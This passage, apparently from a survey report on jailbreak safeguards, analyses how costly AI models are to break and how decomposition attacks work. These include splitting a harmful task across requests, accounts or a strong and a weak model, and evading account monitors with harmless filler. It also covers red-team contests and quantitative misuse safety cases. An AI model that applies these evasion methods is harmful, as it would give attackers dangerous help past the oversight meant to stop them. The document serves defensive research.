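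cost = *c* × [8 + 95*s*] × (*V*/*W*) × *R*.

Here *c* is the price of one attempt and *s* is the share of combinations that pass the quick check. *V* is the number of combinations, *W* is the number expected to pass both checks, and *R* is a correction that grows when the successful combinations resemble each other.

Suppose an attempt costs one cent, a tenth of combinations pass the quick check, one in 50 passes both, and *R* is 2. The attacker makes 8 + 9.5 = 17.5 attempts per combination on average. The cost is $0.01 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $17.50.

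For the four domains other than biology, the formula gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. An attacker who skips the quick check would pay several times as much. Timm and colleagues also varied the other settings. The prices changed, but Grok remained the cheapest to break and Claude and GPT the most expensive.

The choice between averages and the formula matters more when comparing domains. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. Under the formula, the price is $206, the highest of the four domains. Both figures describe the same search, so anyone quoting a price to break a model should also say how they calculated it.

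When the search finds nothing, *W* is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then set *W* to about 3, using the same statistical rule that turns 3,000 failed attempts into an upper limit of 3/3,000. This gives a lower bound of about $14,200 for every domain on Claude and GPT, and for biology on Grok and Gemini. Because the bound is the same in every case, it can't be used to tell which of these defenses is stronger.

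The bound is also weaker than Timm and colleagues claim. Their formula estimates average spending, but they write that if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker must spend at least this much. Some attackers will get lucky and spend less. If three combinations in 1,000 worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100, for less than a third of the average cost. The bound also applies only to an attacker who searches at random through these techniques.

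### The attacks that the leaderboard leaves out

The test excludes every method that repeatedly queries the live target and changes the attack in response, including GCG. It is a static test because the team fixed the attack combinations in advance, though some may be new and some include a scripted follow-up message. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive searches are practical for a few requests but not for thousands of combinations on four models. They acknowledge that these searches can be especially effective against the most robust targets, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

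This limits what can be concluded from the good results much more than from the bad ones. Grok and Gemini failed against a fairly weak attacker, and a stronger one would do at least as well. Claude and GPT passed a test that omits the attacks most likely to beat them. The zeros show that these two had much better protection against recombined public techniques, which is valuable, but not how they would fare against somebody like Felix.

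FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably produces dangerous help in the tested domains. A developer whose model fails hasn't matched defenses that competitors already use, but passing doesn't certify a model as secure. The same argument supports using fixed benchmarks as a minimum bar, though most benchmarks have a much smaller and less varied set of attacks.

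FAR.AI also warns that an attacker refused by one model can try another. In Schneier's attack tree, Claude's resistance adds nothing to the attacker's cost if Grok gives an equally useful answer for $58. Resistance matters more when the better-protected model is also more capable, or when all the capable models are well protected, as these four seem to have been in biology.

### What the prices leave out

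The largest omission is labor. The leaderboard's prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, including the 67 techniques, the software that combines them and the automated graders. If labor cost $50 an hour, two hours of work would cost more than the $58 search. Fair ASR also counts a template as one call, however long it took to write. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without their tools, the figures show relative difficulty, not an absolute price.

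None of these prices includes the cost of getting caught. Suppose an attack takes 5,000 calls at one cent each, for $50. If the company bans an account after every 100 attack calls and a replacement costs $10, the attacker needs 50 accounts and spends another $500, ten times the cost of the calls. Identity checks could raise the price further or stop the attack, because most people can't obtain 50 convincing identities and some won't risk using their real name.

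Expertise and sharing lower the cost of an attack. The red-teamer's combinations succeeded so often against Grok that somebody with the same knowledge would usually need only one or two tries to find a universal jailbreak. Sharing a technique lets others skip the search, even if discovering it cost the first attacker $14,000. Timm and colleagues expect patches to make exact copies of public prompts less effective, but say that the underlying methods can still work in a new form, so the next attacker would pay only to adapt the technique.

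## Experiments with attackers who split a task across requests, accounts or models

The success rates and prices so far are for attackers who try to get a harmful answer from one model. An attacker can also ask only for pieces that look harmless and combine them afterward. A judge that scores each answer separately will record no successful attacks, even if the combined answers give the attacker everything they wanted.

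Spreading a jailbreak over a conversation differs from splitting a task, because the conversation still ends in a harmful answer, which an output filter can block. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares split tasks to a privacy problem. Deleting the names from medical records doesn't make the patients anonymous, because a combination of ordinary facts, such as a birth date and a postcode, may fit only one person.

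### Measuring what the attacker learns

Glukhov and colleagues score the attacker's knowledge instead of the model's answers. Their attacker is a small language model that has to answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. They record the probability it gives to the correct answer before (*p*₀) and after (*p*₁) it has questioned a larger model. The information leakage is

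*p*₁ × log(*p*₁/*p*₀).

If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. The leakage is zero if the attacker already knew the answer.

A filter checked both the questions sent to the larger model and its answers. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, leakage averaged 0.95 when the biology questions were split, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak method PAIR. Splitting also triggered the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack instead of 1.15. On chemistry, the same attacker's advantage over PAIR was not statistically significant. The models are from 2024, and the leakage measure needs a question with a known right answer, which most real projects don't have.

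Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any limit on leakage restricts what honest users can learn about overlapping topics. One of their defenses returns a blank answer at random. If the most revealing question would leak 0.5 and the limit is 0.1, the chatbot can answer only 20% of the time. If the same limit covers ten questions whose leaks add up, each may leak only 0.01, so the chatbot can answer only 2% of the time.

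### Combining a strong model with a weak one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives the attacker a leading model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker open-weight model that accepts them but often carries them out badly. The attacker uses the leading model for difficult but harmless work and the weaker model for easy but harmful work, and succeeds if the final output meets the goal.

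For code and images, the researchers chose how to split the task. For hacking scripts, the weak model did it automatically, by inventing related harmless tasks for the strong model to solve and then using the solutions as examples. These are some of the success rates, with the best result each model achieved alone:

| Task | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 70B: 3.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 42.7% |
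| The same | Mistral 7B: 24.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B: 10.8% | Claude 3 Opus: 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 2% | DALL-E 3: 0% | 30% |

On their own, the strong models failed mainly because they refused, and the weak ones because they lacked the ability. Splitting a task but giving every part to the same model rarely helped, so most of the gain came from combining two models. The code results depend on GPT-4's judgments and on tasks that Claude wrote.

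Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, object that later models with safeguards don't refuse the example tasks from Jones and colleagues, so an attacker could ask for them directly. Brown and colleagues therefore kept a question only if models with safeguards refused it, strong models without safeguards agreed on the answer, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the generated questions passed, which left 50 on biology.

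They define uplift as *r*(attack) − *r*(weak), where *r*(attack) is the share of questions the attacker gets right with the strong model's help and *r*(weak) is the share the weak model gets right alone. The attacker in the main test had a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 12 calls to the target per question. The table shows the share of correct answers on the biology questions:

| Target | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Improved splitting method |
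|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had its largest advantage on GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best, and no advantage on Gemini, which answered most of the questions when asked directly. Splitting may therefore become the best remaining attack as a developer gets better at stopping ordinary jailbreaks. Guessing inflates all the figures, since random guesses would get a quarter of four-option questions right. The extra calls don't explain the gain, because splitting did worse than asking directly on questions that the target answered willingly.

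Newer models have the same weakness when they work as agents, which use software tools as well as write text. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested seven agents on 253 harmful tasks in areas such as financial crime and tampering with audit records. Six of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole, and completed at most 2.8%. The researchers then split each task into about six pieces and cleared the agent's memory after each piece. The same six agents completed 43% to 68% of the tasks, and refused any piece in only 6% to 17% of them. When a split task failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake.

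Three safety filters labeled about 97% of the pieces harmless, but some only looked harmless because the splitting program could hide a harmful instruction from the step that carried it out, so the results reflect both splitting and ordinary concealment.

### Defenses that remember a conversation or an account

A filter can catch a split task only if it examines several requests together, so researchers have built defenses that keep a record of earlier requests. The simplest, such as Miah and colleagues' TRACE and *THRD* (2026), cover one conversation. *THRD* assesses where the whole conversation is heading. It also checks some of the model's answers, but only after sending them, and uses the result when the next message arrives. These defenses reduce privacy only slightly because the model has to read the conversation anyway. An attacker can avoid them by opening a new chat for each piece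 of the task.

A defense that monitors a whole account can connect those chats. *Magnet* (2026) argues that companies should track what a user has gradually obtained across sessions, instead of looking for bad intent in each one. Brown and colleagues tested two defenses of this kind. The first reads only a user's most recent prompts, so an attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless prompts that it no longer reads the suspicious ones. The second keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts, regardless of age, and has a language model read them together.

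The second defense helped. Given a random harmful case and a random harmless one, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ranked the harmful one as more suspicious 71% of the time when it judged single prompts and 86% of the time when it judged accounts. Guessing would give 50%. Harmless filler still raised the number of false alarms considerably.

False alarms matter more when a monitor flags accounts than when it blocks single answers, because the penalty may be a ban. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, then among a million accounts the monitor flags 80 attackers and 9,999 innocent people. The company would need human reviewers or much stronger evidence before banning anyone. To monitor accounts, it also has to keep old prompts and tie them to a person, which some users will reasonably dislike.

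### Defenses that compare accounts

An attacker can also use a different account for each piece. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, supervised several GPT-5.2 agents that each saw only part of the job. Together, the models solved 37% to 40% of a set of hard security puzzles, none of which gpt-oss-120b had solved alone. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught this attack a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks by agents.

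Brown and colleagues then built a monitor that groups similar requests from all accounts. When the requests in a group together look suspicious enough, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for the ordinary monitor at the same false alarm rate. That rate was 1.47%, or 14,700 wrongly refused conversations in a million. Real traffic probably contains a much smaller share of attacks, which would make them harder to find.

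When six red-teamers attacked the monitor for two months, it unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because people reuse variants of the same attack when they switch accounts. Felix, who rewords each request up to 500 times, would produce many such variants. But the monitor intrudes more on privacy than the others do, since the company has to compare the conversations of strangers. The company may refuse a user's request partly because of what other people asked.

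Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, worked out how well any such monitor could do if the company can't link the attacker's accounts. The difficulty is that other people ask for the same pieces for ordinary reasons. To be sure of stopping a task, the monitor has to block every request for at least one of its pieces, including the harmless requests. Let *D* be the smallest number of harmless requests it must block to stop every task. If it may block only *B* of them on average, and the attacker tries each piece once, the lowest attack success rate it can achieve is

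1 − *B*/*D*, or zero if *B* is larger than *D*.

Their 91 programming tasks have 365 pieces. If there is one harmless request for each piece, *D* is 91, so stopping every attack means blocking 91 of 365 harmless requests, or about 25%. A company willing to block only 1% of harmless requests would still let 96% of the attacks through.

Sun and colleagues also tested ten actual policies, including one with no defense. Each was allowed to block up to 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a limit. One was *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a defense by some of the same researchers that uses no account data. In its original test, it reportedly caught more than 76% of split tasks with under 0.2% false alarms. In the retest, it blocked nothing at the threshold chosen to stay within the limits.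 The retest used different tasks, and it also included harmless requests for exactly the same pieces, which makes the problem harder.

Retries make these attacks harder to stop. In one favorable test, a policy stopped every attack when the attacker had one try at each piece of the task, but almost none when the attacker had two.

These results are less discouraging than they seem, partly because they depend on the attacker having a supply of new accounts that look like everyone else's. If ordinary users keep recognizable accounts and only the attacker's are new, a monitor can stop all single-try attacks while blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same pieces. Identity or payment checks would bring a service closer to this situation, but they would exclude some people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

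Second, the 1% limit applies only to harmless requests for the same pieces, which may be a tiny part of a company's traffic. A policy with a perfect list of which request supplied which piece stopped every single-try attack by blocking 22% of these harmless requests. If they made up one request in 1,000, the policy would block about 0.02% of all traffic. A company might accept this for a narrow field such as dangerous biology, but no real monitor has a perfect list, and nearly all the refusals would affect people who work in the field.

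### When the attacker can use another model

All of these monitors belong to a single company. An attacker can send the pieces to several companies, so that none of them sees the whole task. FAR.AI warned that an attacker can also take the whole task to a less protected model.

Kothamasu and colleagues tested whether an open model could complete their tasks without splitting them. They gave each whole task to a small Llama 3.1 model with its refusals removed, and it completed none of the 253. But that model is weak by 2026 standards. One of the six agents that completed at least 43% of the split tasks was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. An attacker who retrained it to stop refusing might complete many of the tasks without splitting them or using a closed model. Even a perfect defense for Claude would do little to protect the public from that attacker.

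Some tasks have a difficult part that only the defended model can do. If that part looks like ordinary engineering, an attacker can get it from the defended model and have a weak model do the rest. Neither splitting the task nor switching models helps if that part is recognizably dangerous on its own, because the defended model can refuse it and the weak model can't do it.

Brown and colleagues (2025) point out that a company's service can be useful even to an attacker who already has an equally good model. The company may run its model 100 times as fast as the attacker's computer can, or connect it to tools and private data the attacker lacks, so refusing the attacker still slows them down.

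The value of a defense can also change while the defended model stays the same. In the insecure-code test by Jones and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus raised the attacker's success rate to 10% when paired with the weak model Llama 2 7B, and to 42.7% when paired with the larger Llama 2 70B. A better open-weight release can therefore make an existing closed model more useful to attackers, until the open-weight model is good enough to replace it. Jones and colleagues want developers to keep testing a model for as long as it is available, because each new model creates new combinations.

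## Expert testing of deployed systems and the safety cases built on it

Most of the experiments so far tested a model on its own or a defense in a laboratory. Experts also attack finished products with all safeguards switched on, usually with the developer's cooperation. Some developers then use the results to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

### What the UK AI Security Institute measured

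Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have run such tests since November 2023, posing as attackers who want answers that the company's policies forbid. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, and the answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

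The institute measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

The two times measure different kinds of work. On the first system, the expert found and applied a jailbreak that was already public, while the second system required a new one. If someone had published that new jailbreak, then until the company fixed it, the next attacker might also have needed only minutes. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

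Xander Davies, who works on these tests, gave more figures in a talk. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, called time a rough metric and said that his team was working on better ones. These are his approximate figures:

| Comparison | Faster to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, different requests | Other harmful requests: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

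A single robustness figure for a model can therefore be badly misleading. A company may truthfully report that its model resists experts for hours, while people on social media post jailbreaks that work on other topics the same day.

The UK AI Security Institute found open-weight models much harder to defend, partly because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. It still sees value in defending closed models, because doing so gives society time to prepare before the same abilities become widely available. In 2025, the institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

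A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. The institute compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes most of the recent progress to companies' investment in defenses. So a developer can't assume that this year's model will resist attacks at least as well as last year's.

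FAR.AI's 2026 tests showed the same uneven protection, with biology the best defended domain. Some companies have extended strong defenses beyond biology. In June 2026, after tests by its own staff and outsiders, Anthropic said the cybersecurity safeguards on its new models were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

### Bounties and contests

A small team of experts can miss an attack that a larger and more varied group would find, so companies also invite outsiders. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes two early tests of the company's filters. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026), the journalist Jeremy Kahn describes a third contest, held on Gray Swan's Arena platform. His account relies on Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson.

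| Contest | Access | People | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first test | By invitation | 405 invited | One technique that got nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give, on most of the questions | Nobody succeeded in over 3,000 hours |
| Anthropic's later challenge | Public | 339 got past the first question | Passing answers to eight questions about chemical weapons | Four people succeeded |
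| Gray Swan's first Arena contest, 2024 | Public | The community grew to about 15,000 | Making a model break its rules | Contestants broke models from every company, some within minutes and the best defended usually within about a day |

These results differ partly because the tests used different definitions of success. Getting a chatbot to break one rule is much easier than getting detailed answers to eight connected questions.

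The four people who succeeded in Anthropic's public challenge spent an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. Their jailbreaks also didn't work automatically on new questions. After answering seven, each of them still needed at least three more hours for the eighth. They also had a grading program that scored their answers along the way, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

The answers the contestants got were usually less detailed than an unprotected model's, averaging 4.8 points over the eight questions compared with 7.0. But Anthropic notes that the contestants moved on as soon as they had a passing answer, so the gap probably overstates how much the jailbreaks damaged the model's abilities.

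The prizes also differ. As of May 2025, Anthropic's continuing bounty program, open to people the company invited or accepted, paid $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan's October 2026 contest offered $300,000 in total, but for prompt injections against AI agents, so we won't learn much about jailbreaks from it.

Anthropic calculates that a $26,000 prize for 50 hours of work comes to $520 an hour, but only winners earn that rate. If an entrant's chance of winning were four in 339, as in the public challenge, the expected payment would be about $307, or $6 an hour. The two programs had different rules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the bounty mostly attracts people who already expect to win or who enjoy the work.

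The most successful red-teamer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson told Kahn that even an undergraduate in a nontechnical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. He has a reason to be encouraging, since he wants to recruit contestants, but if he is right, a lack of technical training may not stop a determined attacker for long.

### When a contest finds nothing

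None of the 405 people succeeded. Under the statistical rule used earlier for failed attempts, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/405, or 0.74%, of similar people would succeed. If 10,000 such people attacked the system, as many as 74 might get through.

This calculation assumes that real attackers try as hard as the contestants did. The 3,000 hours average only about 7.4 for each of the 405 people, and nobody completed the later challenge in under 33 hours. If everyone in the first test had stopped after 7.4 hours, the test could hardly have found a jailbreak that takes 33. Some people probably worked much longer than others. The same total could come from 60 people working 50 hours each, which would be far better evidence about a persistent attacker. A company that reports a failed contest should therefore say how many people kept going for a long time, as well as the total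 hours.

The low number of successes may also reflect the limits of human effort. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with people who had entered its biological weapons bounties between April and September. The comparison paired each of eight questions with each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

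Outsiders may not have an equally good attack system, and a better result on each question doesn't prove that the system found one jailbreak for all of them. Still, the bounty hunters clearly missed a lot. A contest without winners is good evidence that a defense withstands people with the contestants' skill, tools and patience, but the evidence becomes weaker when attackers get better tools.

### The attacker in Anthropic's safety documents

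Developers who rely on these tests have to state which attacker they are defending against. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections in its safety policy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the attackers as individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

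Like OpenAI, Anthropic assumes that such people would need repeated help, which it puts at dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic says that the ASL-3 measures don't aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks, harms unrelated to these weapons, or the extraction of single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, so a screenshot of one forbidden answer doesn't refute the company's claim.

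Anthropic lists seven ways in which such an attacker might get sustained help:

| The attacker's route | Anthropic's main answer |
|---|---|
| Use a public universal jailbreak | These are hard to find, and the company can notice and patch them |
| Find a universal jailbreak alone | Bounty hunters and other people would probably find it soon |
| Buy a private one | The sellers would have to keep it from Anthropic, and the buyer would risk detection |
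| Misuse an exemption meant for vetted users | The company vets and monitors these users |
| Steal the model's weights | The company's security would stop most attackers |
| Use a stolen copy that somebody else shares | The thief would have to share it widely without the company shutting it down |
| Ask harmless-looking questions | The company designed its filters to block this too |

Anthropic considers the first route the most important because such jailbreaks were easy to find for most models at the time. It expected highly effective jailbreaks for its protected models to be publicly available on no more than one day in five to ten. Over a 60-day project, that would still give the attacker 6 to 12 days of access. An attacker who could write down all the important questions in advance might need only one of those days. The protection works much better if new questions keep coming up as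 experiments fail. Anthropic thinks this is more likely but says it is unsure.

The answer to the last route looks weakest because it describes the filters' purpose rather than how well they work. This route needs its own test because split tasks got past other filters in Kothamasu and colleagues' experiments.

Some of Anthropic's evidence also came from conditions that differed from the deployment. The questions in the public challenge were about chemical weapons, while the filters on Claude Opus 4 at first covered only biological ones. The deployed filters were also smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms. To connect the two, Anthropic replayed successful attacks from an earlier bounty against the new filters, which blocked 98.3% of them. The version that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1%. This is a static test, so it can't establish that people would need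 as long to beat the new filters.

Anthropic's policy requires evidence that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help beyond what other tools provide. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop every possible attacker, and its policy follows the second tradition in security engineering, which plans for likely ones.

### What changed in the August 2026 Risk Report

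The second of Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports, from August 2026, covers two kinds of attacker who want chemical or biological weapons. The first is much like the attacker from 2025, who has a basic technical background and wants a known type of weapon. The second, such as a team with moderate resources and expert support, wants a new kind of weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic rates both risks as low.

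Anthropic also changed its threshold for when a model counts as dangerous in the hands of the second attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" such people, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give these attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold, though the same finding might have met the old one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts replacing experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario.

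The company also disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for eleven months on contractors' traffic. A commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier. The company then corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low." Contests on the public product couldn't have found this problem, however skilled the contestants. A safety argument also requires someone to check that every route to the model has the safeguards the red team tested.

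The Risk Report has no chapter on cyberattacks. Mowshowitz understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but finds the omission odd. Cyber operations are among the seven areas of real misuse in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Leaving them out of a report on catastrophes may be defensible, but a "low" rating in that report then doesn't cover all of the company's misuse problem.

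### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it couldn't estimate the risk of catastrophe with confidence, and its argument was mostly qualitative. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a more quantitative method. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The paper's example is for an imaginary company whose chatbot would be dangerous without safeguards.

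The attacker in this example is a novice who has little or no experience in the relevant field, has less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on a project. Experts write a list of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need, and red-teamers try to get the chatbot to answer them. As each red-teamer works, the company records the time spent and the number of requests answered, with partial credit for partly useful answers.

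Account bans need a separate test. Red-teamers who were actually banned would spend much of their time opening new accounts, so the company instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. To set the penalty, a second team tries to get past the company's identity checks and open new accounts. Some methods, such as using a stolen identity, would be illegal to test, so experts estimate how much time those methods would save.

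Patching causes a different problem, because a red-teamer can use a jailbreak faster than a real attacker would. The imaginary company updates its safeguards every 24 hours. A real attacker with a working jailbreak might have use for only a few answers in that time, because the rest of the day goes to other work, but a red-teamer could get through the whole list of requests in one afternoon. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the company patch every 24 hours or after the number of answers a real attacker could use in a day, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are rare, the company can give several red-teamers a slightly different version of each one to get more observations of how patching affects jailbreaks.

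Some evidence suggests that patching works. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date, used a language model to write variations on the older half, and trained a filter on those variations. The success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, though releasing it could take days. The false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

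However, people had written the newer prompts before this patch existed, so none were designed to get around it. The result shows that a patch can stop close variants of an attack. An attacker who sees that a jailbreak has stopped working may try something very different, and Anthropic expects some new attacks to require entirely new defenses, which could take weeks or months.

The next step turns these times into risk. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts a year and *D* the expected damage if one succeeds. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance of success after *t* days of work, and *f*(*t*) describe how long attackers are willing to work. Then

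risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The company calculates the risk with no chatbot, with an unprotected chatbot and with a protected one. The chatbot's uplift is the risk with the protected version minus the risk with no chatbot.

Suppose an attacker with an unprotected chatbot makes *Q* useful requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Let *E*(*r*) be the extra time that the safeguards add. Then

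*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*).

The attacker makes the same progress as before, but *E*(*r*) days later. Delay reduces the risk because some attackers will give up first.

### A worked example

Suppose experts expect two attempts a year, each of which would cause $1 billion of damage if it succeeded. Half of the attackers give up after 30 days of work and the other half after 180. With an unprotected chatbot they would make one useful request a day. The experts estimate these chances of success:

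| Days of work | No chatbot | Unprotected chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0% | 1% |
| 60 | 0% | 4% |
| 90 | 1% | 8% |
| 180 | 2% | 20% |

In the red-team test, each answer takes half a day of jailbreaking. The company patches the jailbreak after every ten answers, and finding another takes ten days, which adds one day per answer. It also bans the account after every ten answers, and getting a new one takes five days, adding another half day per answer. The safeguards therefore add two days per request, so *E*(*r*) = 2*r* days.

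Work that took one day now takes three. After 30 days, an attacker has made the progress they would have made in 10 days with an unprotected chatbot, and their chance of success is 0%. After 180 days, they have made 60 days' progress, and their chance of success is 4%.

| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected successes a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 1% | 0.02 | $20 million |
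| Unprotected chatbot | 10.5% | 0.21 | $210 million |
| Protected chatbot | 2% | 0.04 | $40 million |

The unprotected chatbot would add $190 million of expected damage a year, and the protected one would add $20 million. If the company's limit is $25 million, it can release the protected version.

The method also applies to the UK institute's seven hours. Suppose an attacker finds a universal jailbreak in that time, it works on every request, and the company never patches it. *E*(*r*) is then about one working day, no matter how many requests follow. After 180 days, the attacker has made 179 days' progress and has almost the full 20% chance. Even a 50-hour search would delay the attacker by only about six working days. Since a one-time search delays a long project very little, most of the protection has to come from bans, patches, extra work on each new question, or the attacker's inability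 to find the jailbreak at all.

A release decision can also become outdated if someone publishes a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to keep attacking the product after release, and the company to fix any serious problem within a month or restrict access. When they simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards using example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let somebody cause great harm within days. They also assume that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic.

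### Whether red-teamers resemble attackers

All of these estimates depend on the red team being at least as good as the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues require its members to be more skilled on average than individual novices, with at least the same resources and strong incentives. The company should hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them for success, and avoid giving them company shares, which might rise in value if the model passes. The red team should also have whatever a novice could get, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets.

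For a novice working alone, the assumption is plausible and probably cautious. Professional red-teamers know far more about jailbreaking than most people who have a science degree and a motive to cause harm. In this safety case, they can also choose the easiest requests first and see how each answer scored, while a real attacker has to make requests in the order the project requires and may waste weeks on a wrong answer.

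But a novice can get a private jailbreak from a more skilled person, and then has that person's abilities, at least for this part of the project. Suppose that in the worked example 5% of attackers have a private jailbreak that no patch or ban affects. Their average chance of success is 10.5% instead of 2%, which raises the overall average to about 2.4%. The chatbot's uplift rises from $20 million to $28.5 million a year, which is over the company's limit. The company would therefore have made the wrong decision even if the red team were better than 95% of attackers.

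Clymer and colleagues partly deal with this by having the company search for jailbreaks online and buy those a novice could afford. That helps with jailbreaks on the open market, but not with those shared among friends or within a group. Anthropic's argument that others would soon discover a private jailbreak has the same weakness, since it depends on how many people are looking and whether they report what they find.

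Better tools could make the assumption fail for far more than 5% of attackers. Suppose an automated system cuts the delay from two days per request to one. After 180 days, the attackers have made 90 days' progress instead of 60, and their chance of success is 8%. The uplift rises to $60 million a year, three times the original estimate. Anthropic's automated red-teaming result makes a change of this size believable, although bans and identity checks may be harder to speed up than the search for a jailbreak. A company can reduce the problem by giving its red team the best tools attackers could plausibly have and repeating the test when those tools improve.

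The example is also sensitive to numbers that no red team can supply, such as how many people will try and how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say that several of its assumptions are false but can be replaced with more cautious ones. It is most useful for finding which assumption would change the decision.

A developer can check some of these assumptions against its records of accounts banned for misuse. These records show how long the users kept trying, whether they shared techniques and how quickly they came back. They leave out everyone the developer failed to catch, but they are evidence about people who actually wanted to misuse the model, which a paid red team can't provide.

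## What recorded misuse shows about real attackers

AI companies ban accounts that misuse their models and publish some of the cases. The people in these cases actually wanted the model's help, so the records can show what attackers are trying to do, how they get access and how they respond when the model refuses. The records are much weaker evidence of how common each kind of attacker is.

### A year of banned accounts

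In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The team chose them from a larger group of such bans because each had enough detail to match the person's methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of cyberattack techniques. People banned after a request or two probably left too little to classify, so the sample likely favors those who used Claude for longer.

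| What people used Claude for | Share of accounts |
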